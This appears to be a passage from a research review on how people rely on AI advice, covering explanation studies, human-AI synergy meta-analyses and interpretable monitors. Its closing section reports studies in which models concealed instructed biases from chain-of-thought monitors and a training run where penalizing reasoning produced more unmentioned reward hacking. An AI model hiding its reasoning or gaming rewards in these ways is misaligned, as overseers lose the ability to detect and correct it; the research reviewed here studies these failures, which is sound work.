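Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, separated the effect of an explanation from the effect of the answer it accompanies. Their first study gave 27 master's students puzzles in which a grid of shapes has one panel missing. Participants chose an answer, saw the AI's answer, and then saw an explanation, and they could revise their choice at each step. The explanation was either a written argument or a heatmap, which colours the parts of the image that most affected the AI's output.

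Participants became more confident in their answers after seeing the explanation, but not more accurate. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when they saw the AI's answer, and was 48.8% after the explanation. Their confidence, on a scale from 1 to 5, barely changed after the AI's answer (3.66 to 3.61) but rose to 3.81 after the explanation.

The second study compared five groups of 20 people on ten puzzles each. One group worked alone and got 24.6% right. The other four saw an AI's answers, six of them right and four wrong. One of these groups saw only the answers, and each of the others also saw a written explanation, a heatmap or the AI's probability for each option. Accuracy in these four groups ranged from 53.5% to 60.5%.

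Cohen and colleagues also measured recovery, the share of the AI's errors for which the participant gave the correct answer. Recovery was 16.2% with written explanations and 37.5% with probabilities, but the latest version of the paper reports that recovery did not differ significantly among the four groups (p = .055). Each rate comes from only 80 answers. The two groups also had different AI models and partly different puzzles, so the type of support may not explain the gap. Recovery also requires solving the puzzle, so spotting the AI's error without finding the right answer counts as a failure.

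Participants may not have used all the information in the probabilities. Cohen and colleagues calculated the accuracy of a rule that used the AI's answer when its top two probabilities were more than ten points apart, and the participant's answer otherwise. The rule would have been 69.5% accurate, compared with the 60.5% that the same participants achieved. The researchers set the ten-point threshold before examining participants' performance, but they did not test the rule on a separate group.

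### Problems beyond the reader's ability

Explanations may matter most to people who can't solve a problem themselves. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave high-school graduates mathematics, physics and chemistry questions from a difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. Participants knew enough to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem. Each saw eight answers from a language model, half of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for each answer they correctly identified as right or wrong. The study had five groups of 25 people.

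| What participants saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 |
| Argument that the answer is right | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 |
| The model's full written reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 |
| Summary of that reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 |

In Palod and colleagues' study, people accepted wrong answers least often when they saw arguments for and against. Showing the full reasoning widened the gap between acceptance of right and wrong answers just as much, by raising acceptance of right answers without raising acceptance of wrong ones. Each rate rests on about 100 judgments, which gives a standard error of roughly five points, so most of the differences between explanations could be due to chance. These figures support a weaker conclusion than the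 one Palod and colleagues draw, which is that only the two-sided arguments improved people's judgment and the other explanations mainly persuaded them.

Participants also rated whether each explanation helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. They gave the best ratings to the one-sided arguments, which a different model had written after the fact, and the worst to the full reasoning. When they found the full reasoning helpful, they accepted the answer 86.7% of the time, and 55.8% of their judgments were correct. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted the answer only 35.6% of the time, and 66.7% of their judgments were correct. Reasoning that a reader can't follow may therefore be a useful warning. A developer who replaced it with something smoother could raise satisfaction and remove the warning. (Whether written reasoning describes what actually produced the answer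 is a separate question.)

### Explanations of bias in parole decisions

An explanation can also describe a system's general faults instead of the case at hand. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) asked 48 people in the United States to decide whether to grant parole to a series of candidates. The candidates' profiles came from real criminal records, altered so that race and sex were unrelated to reoffending. Each participant decided 8 cases alone, 16 with an AI recommendation, and 32 with a recommendation and a chart showing how biased the AI was and which facts contributed to the bias. The recommendations were right exactly half the time, and a random-number generator produced the charts.

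Accuracy stayed close to 60% in all three conditions, as expected, since neither the recommendation nor the chart carried any information about the candidate. But the average gap between a participant's accuracy on Black candidates and on white candidates fell from 26.6 points to 16.7 and then to 11.1. Daish and colleagues attribute the improvement over unaided decisions to the explanations.

The number of cases can explain this pattern. If a participant is right 60% of the time for both groups, chance alone produces an average gap, in either direction, of about 27 points with four candidates from each group, 19 with eight and 14 with 16. The observed gaps are no larger than these. Daish and colleagues report that a simulation before the study found no significant effect of the unequal numbers, but the pattern closely matches what we would expect from chance. The study therefore gives little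 reason to think that the charts made anyone fairer. They did make the software harder to use, lowering its usability score from 72.8 to 65.2 out of 100.

### Explanations that point to evidence

Explanations did much better in the third study by Cohen and colleagues, which used logic questions from the LSAT. Eighty students, in four groups of 20, each answered ten questions with help from ChatGPT-5, which was right on six.

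| What participants saw | Accepted the AI's right answers | Recovered from its errors | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Answer and expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and AI's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

People who saw the AI's explanations were significantly more accurate than every other group. They accepted more right answers and also recovered from more errors, which would not have happened if the explanations had only made the AI more persuasive. The evidence on recovery is less certain because the paper reports identical test statistics for recovery and accuracy, and one of them is probably a copying error. Even this group left more than half of the AI's mistakes uncorrected.

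Written explanations may have helped on the LSAT questions and not on the picture puzzles because everything needed to answer an LSAT question is in its text, so a reader can compare each claim in the explanation with the passage. To check a written explanation of a picture puzzle, she must first translate the words back into shapes. Another possible reason is that the researchers asked ChatGPT-5 to comment on every LSAT answer option, whereas the puzzle explanations justified only the AI's choice. The studies also used different models, and Cohen and colleagues say they cannot separate these causes.

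The experts' explanations covered the same questions but helped much less. Cohen and colleagues took them from the earlier experiment by Bansal and colleagues, who wrote the arguments for wrong options to match the tone and length of those for right ones, so readers had few clues that an answer was wrong. The AI's own explanations may have had more visible flaws when its answer was wrong, but the study did not test this.

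In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) studied a quiz tournament in which 23 experienced players worked in teams with 16 AI agents. On some questions, the players first agreed on an answer, then saw two agents' answers, each with a confidence figure and an explanation, before giving a final answer. One question asked for the element midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table. The first agent reasoned correctly but made an arithmetic error, and answered carbon with 93% confidence. The second answered nitrogen with 87% confidence. Anyone who knew that boron is element 5 and fluorine is element 9 could see that the answer was element 7, nitrogen. The team kept its own answer, nitrogen, and scored.

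Gor and colleagues found that teams were 12% more likely to abandon their own wrong answer when an explanation cited specific clues from the question. Explanations were not assigned at random, so this is an association. Explanations that cited clues also tended to accompany correct answers, so the teams may have been responding to something else about those answers. According to an observer who recorded the players' reasons, players cited explanations in only 4.4% of their decisions and agreement between the agents in 54.8%.

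Players also responded to superficial features. Whether an explanation contained quotations predicted their choice of answer well, but the best predictors of a correct answer were signs that the agent had understood the question and reasoned coherently. A quotation helps only someone who checks that it supports the answer, and people might trust a system that quoted irrelevant text just as much.

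### Explaining why a system is unsure

A system can also explain what makes it uncertain. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* includes two papers on this idea, both about checking factual claims. The first, *Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking* (Sun, Warren and colleagues, 2025), describes CLUE, a method that finds the pairs of phrases in the claim and the evidence that matter most to the model's verdict. CLUE labels each pair as agreeing, conflicting or unrelated, then has the model explain how these relations affect its certainty.

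In a study by Sun and colleagues, twelve people ranked three explanations for each of 40 claims, two from versions of CLUE and one from an ordinary prompt. A CLUE explanation ranked first for helpfulness 73% of the time and for overall quality 67.8% of the time. But because two of the three explanations came from CLUE, random ranking would put one of them first 67% of the time. The preference for CLUE was therefore modest for helpfulness and almost absent for overall quality. Sun and colleagues did not measure whether the explanations improved anyone's decisions.

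In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) had 208 people assess eight claims, such as that a windmill never generates as much energy as it took to build. An AI labelled each claim true or false and gave its certainty, and half of its verdicts were wrong. Participants could use the verdict or decide that the claim needed more research. One group also saw an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, another saw reasons for its verdict, and a third saw neither. Everyone could click to open the two documents the verdict was based on.

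| Explanation | Used the AI's right verdicts | Used its wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.8% | 35.5% |
| Reasons for the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% |
| Reasons for uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% |

All three groups distinguished right verdicts from wrong ones fairly well, and the type of explanation made no significant difference. Participants said they had used the documents in 67.8% of their decisions, more than any other source of information. People in the group without explanations were more likely to open all the documents (83%, against 55% and 57% in the other groups), so the explanations may have saved some reading without making decisions noticeably worse. Some participants found the explanations of uncertainty confusing because a single explanation could list reasons for and against the same verdict.

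Warren and colleagues did not include a group without the documents, so the experiment cannot show how much the documents improved decisions. In a trial run with no time limit, people often read the documents and ignored the AI. The researchers removed the names of the sources and told participants to treat the evidence as reasonably reliable. Some participants took statistics as a sign of credibility. Real users must also judge whether a source is credible, which takes longer than opening it.

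### What separates the successes from the failures

Readers could check the more successful explanations against something outside them: a maze, the text of a logic question, or the clues in a quiz. They could also check explanations against the picture puzzles, but comparing pictures with words was not easy. The randomly generated bias charts had no connection with the parole candidates.

Having something to check against is not enough, however. In the experiment by Bansal and colleagues, people could read the reviews themselves, yet highlighting words in them did not help, probably because judging a short review takes little more effort than checking the highlights. An explanation also has to expose a flaw when the output is wrong. Careful reading will not reveal the error if the argument for a wrong answer looks as sound as the argument for a right one. Presenting arguments on both sides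 may help by showing readers where to look, but the evidence for this is still weak.

Only the maze studies directly varied how much effort checking took. The other comparisons are between experiments that also differed in their tasks, models and participants. The exam problems are a partial exception to the pattern, since full written reasoning seemed to help people who could rarely solve the problem, perhaps because they could still spot a step that made no sense.

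Highlighting would be most useful to the doctor with the suspicious lump if it drew her attention to something she had missed and could assess herself. If she can't judge the highlighted area, the highlighting may only make her more confident. A statement that the lump has grown by four millimetres since last year's scan is easier to test, because she can measure the lump in both scans. Even if the statement is right, she still has to decide how much that growth raises the chance of cancer.

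## Does a person with an AI adviser do better than either alone?

A doctor with an AI adviser can be more accurate than she would be alone but less accurate than the AI would be alone. Researchers call it augmentation when a person does better with the AI than without it, and synergy when the two together do better than either would alone.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) illustrates the difference between helping people and achieving synergy, which means that people with AI do better than either alone. It describes an experiment that used the same design for several tasks. People looking for fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, but the AI alone was right 73% of the time. People identifying birds in photographs were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI, while the AI alone was again right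 73% of the time. The AI helped people on both tasks, but only the bird task produced synergy.

### The average across experiments

Vaccaro and colleagues combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Some experiments measured accuracy and others measured error or quality, so the researchers converted every result to a common scale, Hedges' g:

g = J × (average score together − average score in the comparison) ÷ standard deviation

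The standard deviation measures how widely scores vary, and J is a factor slightly below 1 that corrects for the fact that small samples tend to exaggerate differences. If doctors alone average 70% with a standard deviation of 10 points, a g of 0.5 means doctors with the AI average about 75%.

Most of the systems in that analysis were not generative. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated it for generative AI, using 1,955 results from 420 papers. The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals.

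| | 2024 analysis | October 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Together, compared with people alone | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
| Together, compared with the better of the two | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |
| Results behind the second comparison | 370 | 171 |

In both analyses, people with AI help did better on average than people alone, but worse than whichever of the person or the AI was better alone. The two 2026 figures come from largely different sets of studies, since only 54 of the 451 experiments also tested the AI by itself. The comparison with the better of the two is also slightly too strict, because it uses the higher score as the standard, and chance helps decide which score is higher when the person and the AI are about equally good.

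The results vary widely around these averages. I² estimates how much of the variation among results reflects real differences between experiments rather than sampling error. In the 2026 analysis it was 92.9% for augmentation and 93.8% for synergy, so a hospital can't assume that its own system will perform like the average. Without eight outlying experiments, the average synergy effect shrinks to −0.20 but is still significantly below zero. For augmentation, smaller experiments reported larger gains, possibly because small studies with unremarkable results tend to go unpublished.

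Some people working with an AI do better than either would alone. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), people who managed stock with suggestions from a language model scored 0.534 on average, about 10% higher than the 0.484 for the better of the person and the model alone (p = 0.0001). Even when working alone, the people and the model had recommendations from a conventional planning algorithm.

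AI agents did most of the work for the 2026 analysis. They followed citations from an initial set of papers to 15,495 records, kept 2,403 after reading the abstracts and 420 after reading the full papers, and then extracted the numbers. The process repeats on a schedule, so the estimates will change as new studies appear. A model from another company checked 30 papers at each stage. Its decisions matched 90% of the agents' decisions on abstracts and 83% of those on full papers. It found no wrong numbers in the 30 papers it checked for data extraction, but a sample that small could miss an error that affects up to one paper in ten. The researchers also checked 30 papers per stage themselves, which they call only a sanity check.

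### What goes with better or worse results

In the 2024 analysis, the combination beat both the person and the AI when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). The person made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems, and Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. Tasks where people chose among fixed options showed a loss (g = −0.27). Tasks where they created something, such as a text or an image, showed a small gain that could be due to chance (g = 0.19), though the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant.

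Explanations made no significant difference in the 2024 analysis. In the 2026 analysis, experiments in which the AI gave an explanation showed larger gains over people alone (p = 0.002). This does not establish that explanations caused the gains, because Vaccaro and colleagues analysed each feature separately, although features overlap across experiments, and did not correct for the number of features they tested. If researchers tend to add explanations to more accurate systems, for example, the accuracy could account for the result. Explanations had no such link with synergy, where the person and AI together outperform either alone. We would expect this pattern if explanations mainly persuade people to follow an AI that performs better than they do.

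Division of labour, in which the person and the AI handle different parts of a task, was associated with larger gains over people alone (p = 0.005) and better synergy results (p = 0.031). The same cautions apply, and the second p-value is weak evidence because so many features were tested. Vaccaro and colleagues call these findings exploratory and recommend controlled experiments.

### How much a combination could achieve

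*Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) defines complementarity, another name for synergy, as something a team either has or lacks, which does not show how much better the team could have done. Guo and colleagues measure this with reliance loss and discrimination loss, which add up to the team's whole shortfall from a rational benchmark. The benchmark is the expected score of an ideal decision-maker who sees the case and both answers and chooses between them. If the total is above 1, as it was for the doctor who disagreed with her system on 30 scans, the team did worse than the better of its two members alone.

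Guo and colleagues applied this method to the experiment by Bansal and colleagues on law-school admission questions. People working with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone, but they gained only a small part of the possible improvement. They followed the AI more often than an ideal decision-maker would have, but nearly all the shortfall came from following it in the wrong cases, so a general warning to rely on it less would have helped very little.

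In an earlier experiment by Lai and Tan on fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than people that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little by using people's answers as well as the AI's. No display could have produced much synergy. When an experiment finds no synergy, the reason may therefore be that little was possible.

The benchmark is hard to estimate when every case is different. Guo and colleagues mainly calculated it as if the ideal decision-maker knew the recorded outcomes, which makes it too high. They report that their conclusions held when they grouped similar cases to avoid this.

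### Counting the same evidence twice

People can also do worse with an informative adviser than with none. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, prove that for common measures of error

benefit of advice = value of what the AI adds − cost of using it badly

The first term is the AI's value of information, which is never negative. Advice does harm when the cost of misuse is larger.

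Suppose a disease affects one patient in 1,000, and a doctor and an AI each flag 70% of patients who have it and 1% of those who don't. If one has flagged a patient and the other hasn't yet reported, she has a 6.5% chance of having the disease. If both flag her and their errors are independent, the chance is 83.1%. But if both flags come from the same shadow on the same scan, and both sources would always flag that shadow, the second flag adds no information and the chance is still 6.5%. In that case, treating the AI's flag as an independent second opinion is a mistake called correlation neglect, and it will make the doctor far too sure.

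In the model by Amin and colleagues, evidence comes in many small pieces of equal quality. The doctor and the AI each average the pieces they have. The overlap, λ, is the share of the AI's pieces that the doctor already has. An ideal doctor would count each piece once, but a doctor with correlation neglect weights the two averages as if they had no pieces in common, so she counts the shared pieces twice.

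The table shows three cases for a doctor with ten pieces of evidence and no other knowledge. It gives the average squared error, scaled so that a single piece of evidence has an error of 1.

| AI's pieces | Shared with the doctor | Doctor alone | AI alone | Together, with double counting | Together, ideally |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 0.100 | 0.200 | 0.076 | 0.071 |
| 5 | 4 | 0.100 | 0.200 | 0.102 | 0.091 |
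| 20 | 8 | 0.100 | 0.050 | 0.051 | 0.045 |

With an overlap of one piece in five, the advice helps even a doctor who double-counts. When four of the five are shared, the AI still offers something new, but she would do better without it. In this set-up, advice makes her worse whenever

AI's pieces < (2λ − 1) × doctor's pieces

Advice therefore can't harm her if she already has no more than half of the AI's evidence. In the last row she has two pieces that the AI lacks, but double counting hurts her more than they help, so the AI alone does slightly better than she does with its advice.

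Amin and colleagues conclude that if AI systems improve and people's use of them does not, the AI alone will eventually be the best choice. They expect the overlap between the AI's evidence and the person's to depend mainly on the field. A better model that draws on the same kinds of records will find about the same proportion of evidence the person already knows, though new sensors or new kinds of records could change that. Their result is mathematical and does not show how often doctors count evidence twice. A doctor who knew which findings the AI had used could discount them, and human-aligned calibration avoids the problem by including the doctor's own opinion in the AI's confidence figure.

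### Changing when the advice appears

A person who sees an AI's advice from the start may never form her own view. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) tested two ways of delaying the advice. Participants judged whether two photographs showed the same man, and the AI was right on 92.5% of the pairs.

In one experiment, 86 people each judged 40 pairs without advice, 40 with the AI's advice on the screen from the start, and 40 where they answered first and saw the AI's answer only if it differed from theirs. They were right about 92.3% of the time with immediate advice and 93.2% with delayed advice, a difference that was not significant. Both figures were significantly higher than without advice.

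People used the delayed advice quite selectively. When they disagreed with the AI, they switched to its answer about 59% of the time if it was right and 16% if it was wrong, so they still rejected about four in ten of its valid corrections. The method also gives no warning when the person and the AI make the same mistake, which happened on 1.9% of all pairs.

In another experiment, 80 people could ask for advice when they wanted it, and did so for 26.5% of the pairs. Their overall accuracy was about the same as with automatic advice. They did slightly worse on pairs the AI had judged correctly, because they often went without advice that would have helped.

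### Making people think before they accept

Cognitive forcing functions are measures that force people to think, such as an enforced wait. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) cites earlier work in which the versions that best reduced overreliance were often the ones people found frustrating or cumbersome. In their review of experiments, *Do People Appropriately Rely on AI-Advice?*, Raees, Khan and colleagues (2026) similarly conclude that engaging with advice helps people rely on it appropriately but has drawbacks.

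Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, compared three changes to a language model's advice in an experiment with 400 people. One added a fixed sentence reminding people to verify the information. Another highlighted words the model had given a low probability. The third left out the final answer, so people had to work it out from the model's argument. Participants answered each question alone before seeing the model's advice, and half the advice on the logic questions was wrong.

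| Added to advice on logic questions | Followed advice that was better than their own answer | Kept their own answer when the advice was no better |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66% | 44% |
| Reminder to verify | 71% | 56% |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 62% |
| Final answer left out | 58% | 63% |

Highlighting and leaving out the answer made people significantly more likely to resist unhelpful advice, but they also seemed to follow less of the good advice. Only the reminder significantly improved the ratio between following good advice and following bad advice (p = 0.04, with no correction for the number of tests). None of the additions significantly changed accuracy. Across all groups, accuracy rose from 36.0% before the advice to 46.1% after it. It would have reached 62.1% if people had always chosen the right answer when either they or the model had it.

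People also estimated how many beans were in a jar. When the model's advice left out the final number, the share who moved towards advice that was better than their own guess fell from 91% to 67%. People given this advice also spent nearly twice as long on it, relative to the time they had taken for their first guess. The reminder took much less time, but Bo and colleagues warn that regular users may learn to ignore it.

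Measures that force people to think do not always work, even against overreliance. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study with 373 participants in which AI recommendations biased judgments of whether psychiatric patients would become violent, and three such measures failed to reduce that bias.

### Dividing the cases

An organisation can send some cases to the AI and others to people, instead of having a person review every answer. This works if the organisation can predict which will be right. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested this approach on questions about facts, long documents and deception. People were right on 49.9% of the test questions and GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, on 68.9%. Choosing between their answers by confidence raised accuracy only to 69.3%. People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of the questions,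 and the model's confidence did little to identify them.

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, looked for tasks where combining human and AI judgments could help more. They collected judgments from 416 people on 3,957 items, such as whether an AI agent's plan was safe. Majority answers from groups of three people were right 62.5% of the time, and Anthropic's Sonnet model was right 65.3% of the time. Always choosing the right answer when either the group or the model gave it would have raised accuracy to 78.0%.

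Practical methods recovered almost none of that gain. Shi and colleagues tested 260 combinations of tasks, confidence measures and types of help. Even when they picked the best rule for each combination after seeing the results, the average was 0.3 points below the better single source. The 78.0% figure is also inflated by lucky guesses. On yes-or-no questions, someone who tossed a coin would be right on half of the AI's errors, but no rule could identify those cases in advance.

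People who had AI help with the same tasks made errors more like the AI's. When they saw up to three possible answers from Sonnet, their accuracy on items that Sonnet got wrong was 20.6%, compared with 36.7% for people without help. On items that Sonnet got right, their accuracy was 7.3 points higher than that of people without help. These comparisons do not establish cause, because Shi and colleagues did not isolate the effect of the help. When Sonnet's top answer was wrong and another on the list was right, people who picked from the list chose the right one only 11% of the time on one set of questions and 16% on another, though picking at random would have found it at least a third of the time.

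### Dividing the parts of a task

A finer division of work gives the AI the parts of a question it is sure of and leaves the rest to the person. Xu and colleagues tested this on questions where GPT-5-mini had low confidence. People's accuracy rose by 10 points on questions that needed a factual search, 25 on questions about long texts and 18 on very hard academic questions. It did not improve on three sets of questions about deception. Xu and colleagues suspect that the model split up the topic of a conversation and left out whether someone in it was being deceptive.

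Dividing the work this way may also leave the person with nothing to do. When Shi and colleagues used a similar method for questions about different cultures, the AI filled in 96% of the parts and left none blank in 86.5% of sessions. People were again reviewing the AI's answers, a task in which they tend to accept its errors.

### Correcting people's confidence in themselves

A doctor choosing between her own answer and the AI's needs to know how reliable each is. Telling people only about the AI's reliability has limited effect. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, people who learned that their AI was overconfident rejected more of its advice, both good and bad. In *Are You Really Sure?*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2024) instead tried correcting people's confidence in their own judgment.

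In the study's main test, 117 people guessed whether individuals had high or low incomes, with help from an AI that was right 75% of the time. About half first had a practice session that showed them how their confidence compared with their accuracy. This group was then better calibrated and more accurate than the rest. They rejected right advice less often, but followed wrong advice about as often.

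Much of the benefit came before the AI was involved. People who had the session were right 78% of the time on their own, and seeing the AI's answers did not significantly improve their accuracy. They also tended to choose whichever answer, their own or the AI's, was given with more confidence, so they made more errors than the others when the AI was wrong with high confidence or right with low confidence. The session takes time and requires cases with known answers. In a separate test, asking people to think of reasons they might be wrong also improved their calibration, but they found it more demanding and liked it less.

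*Beyond Awareness* (Cau and Spano, 2025) used a similar method and found weaker effects. In a group of 128 people, 90.6% were overconfident. In a follow-up with 159 others, feedback on people's calibration did not make them more accurate or better calibrated in later decisions without AI. Those who then had an AI's help improved, but apparently by copying its answers and its confidence. Cau and Spano compared the same people's earlier and later decisions, whereas Ma and colleagues compared people who had the session with people who hadn't.

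### When should the AI decide alone?

If accuracy were all that mattered, the AI should decide alone wherever it is more accurate than a person using its advice. In the face-matching experiment, people who saw the AI's advice from the start were about as accurate as the AI alone, so they added almost no accuracy. A hospital can't make this comparison unless it has tested the AI alone, which most experiments don't do.

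The choice can also differ from case to case. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) describes a rule that releases as many AI answers as possible without review, while keeping the error rate among them below a set limit, and sends the rest to experts. Experts must first grade enough of the AI's work to show where it is reliable.

However, accuracy treats all errors alike. Suppose that on 1,000 patients an AI alone makes 60 errors: 30 missed cancers and 30 needless biopsies. A doctor with its help makes 90 errors: 10 missed cancers and 80 needless biopsies. If a missed cancer again counts as much as nine needless biopsies, the AI's errors are equivalent to 300 needless biopsies and the doctor's to 170, so the less accurate arrangement is much better. The experiment by Shi and colleagues provides a real example. People recognised 89.7% of detailed unsafe plans without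 help, but 81.2% and 84.9% with the two kinds of AI help. They became better at recognising safe plans, but that would do little to make up for the decline if their job was to stop dangerous ones.

Vaccaro and colleagues note that law, ethics or safety may rule out full automation. In those cases, the useful comparison is between a person with the AI and a person without it, and on average the AI helps. In a later analysis, they add that the estimates leave out long-term effects such as learning and the loss of skill that Bainbridge described in process plants.

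People's judgments may also be worth keeping because their mistakes differ from an AI's. In the data from Shi and colleagues, the errors of people and models had a correlation of 0.41, compared with 0.60 for two models from different companies. A second AI would therefore have caught fewer of the first one's errors than people could, at least on these tasks. But people made more of the same mistakes as the AI when they had its help. A hospital that lets an AI decide routine cases could have doctors read a sample of them without seeing its output. The doctors would stay in practice and might catch errors that the AI's advice would have led them to accept, though the hospital would have to pay for readings that usually change nothing.

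## What can an interpretable monitor tell the person in charge?

A hospital that lets an AI system decide routine cases cannot have a doctor check them all, so it needs a way to choose which ones she reviews. A monitor watches the system and raises an alarm when something seems wrong. An interpretable monitor also reports what it found in a form the doctor can understand and check. These reports help her if alarms are more common on wrong outputs than on right ones and she can tell from a report whether the alarm is correct.

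Monitors differ mainly in what they take as input:

| Monitor | What it reads | What it might report |
|---|---|---|
| Input and performance check | Incoming cases, and outcomes once they are known | This scan is unlike those in the system's tests |
| Reasoning monitor | The text a model writes before it answers | The reasoning refers to the patient's insurance |
| Probe | The model's activations | A score for how likely a sentence is to be invented |
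| Activity-to-text tool | The model's activations | A paragraph describing what they represent |

### Unfamiliar cases and declining performance

A system's test results apply only to cases like those in the test. Conformal prediction is one way to notice a different sort of case, because its prediction set is empty when no answer qualifies. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, treat an empty set as a sign that the input is too unusual to classify.

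The number of false alarms from this check has a known limit. An empty set never contains the true answer, so for ordinary cases

Pr(empty set) ≤ Pr(true answer is not in the set) ≤ α

If the hospital sets α at 5%, no more than about 5% of ordinary scans will trigger the alarm. But unusual scans aren't guaranteed to trigger it. A system given a scan of the wrong organ may still report "benign, 95%", and the resulting set would look just like the set for an easy case.

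The hospital can also count these alarms. Suppose it takes 1,000 scans a month and about 50 of them normally produce an empty set. If 120 do so in the month after a new scanner arrives, chance can't plausibly explain the increase, because the monthly count normally varies by only about seven either way. Within weeks, and without waiting for biopsy results, the hospital knows that the scans have changed, but not whether the system has become less accurate.

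Detecting a fall in accuracy requires many known outcomes. If a system is normally right 90% of the time, its measured accuracy over n cases has a standard error of √(0.9 × 0.1 / n). For 100 cases that is 3 percentage points, so a result of 85% could easily be bad luck. For 400 cases it is 1.5 points, and 85% would be clear evidence of a decline. A hospital that learns 100 outcomes a month would therefore need about four months to be confident of a five-point drop.

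### A second model that reads the reasoning

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps, called the chain of thought, before they answer. This text is often too long for a person to read in every case, so developers have a second model read it and flag anything concerning. The monitor can report only what the text contains, so its value depends on faithfulness, meaning how accurately the text describes what produced the answer.

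Nobody can directly observe what produced an answer, so researchers change the question and see whether the answer changes. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) added hints to multiple-choice questions and examined the cases in which a model switched to the hinted answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%.

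Duzan and Cooper Stickland (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings*, tested how much a monitor can detect from a model's written reasoning. They asked seven reasoning models to make everyday choices, answer hard exam questions, complete coding tasks, and rate essays, job candidates and patients. Each prompt contained an irrelevant influence, such as a patient's comment that Mercury was in retrograde. One version of the prompt only included the influence, while the other also told the model to act on it and conceal having done so. A monitor based on OpenAI's GPT-5 then looked for signs of the influence in the reasoning.

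When a model's behaviour changed after an explicit instruction, the monitor detected the change in 60% to 94% of cases, because the models tended to repeat the instruction in their reasoning. Without an instruction, the detection rate was 41 to 46 percentage points lower on two of the four kinds of task, 11 points lower on a third and about the same on the fourth. Most earlier tests of reasoning monitors used explicit instructions or incentives to hide something, so they probably overestimate how well a monitor would detect a bias that nobody asked for.

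A monitor must also avoid false alarms. Its score, between 0 and 1, is the share of influenced cases it detects multiplied by the share of uninfluenced cases in which it raises no alarm. Duzan and Cooper Stickland cite a broad set of 2025 tests with scores of about 0.7 to 0.8. On their own tasks without an instruction, the scores were 0.16 for everyday choices, 0.49 for ratings, 0.18 for exam questions and 0.81 for coding.

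The monitor also had an advantage that a hospital's would lack, because it was checking for a specific, known influence. But it received only summaries of the three Claude models' reasoning, which may have left out some mentions of that influence.

On everyday choices, the monitor detected 16% of the unspoken influences. When Duzan and Cooper Stickland added instructions like those a developer might use to keep a model on topic, the monitor detected only 5%, although the irrelevant remarks still changed the models' choices. If a hospital tells its system to disregard irrelevant details, the system's reasoning could look more impartial without its decisions becoming any less biased.

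Written reasoning is more revealing on problems that a model can't solve without it. In one variant, the researchers split the influential fact into several statements that the model had to connect, and detection on everyday choices rose from 12% to 51%.

Newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, and that OpenAI found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less monitorable than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Pachocki and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, studied two indirect measures at OpenAI. One was how much a model can do without written reasoning, which increased with improvements in basic text prediction and some design changes. The other was how far a model can control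 what its reasoning contains, which reinforcement learning and training on model-written text could increase. They call both measures imperfect but conclude that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their written reasoning.

### What happened when training penalized the reasoning

Developers can weaken a reasoning monitor by accident. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) analyses a small training run, separate from any production model, in which a penalty for reward hacking (earning the reward without doing the task properly) also applied to the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026) quotes the results in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

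Over training, the frequency of words about shortcuts in the model's reasoning fell by 61%, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the training process had no access to the reasoning, mentions stayed roughly constant, which is evidence that the penalty caused the change.

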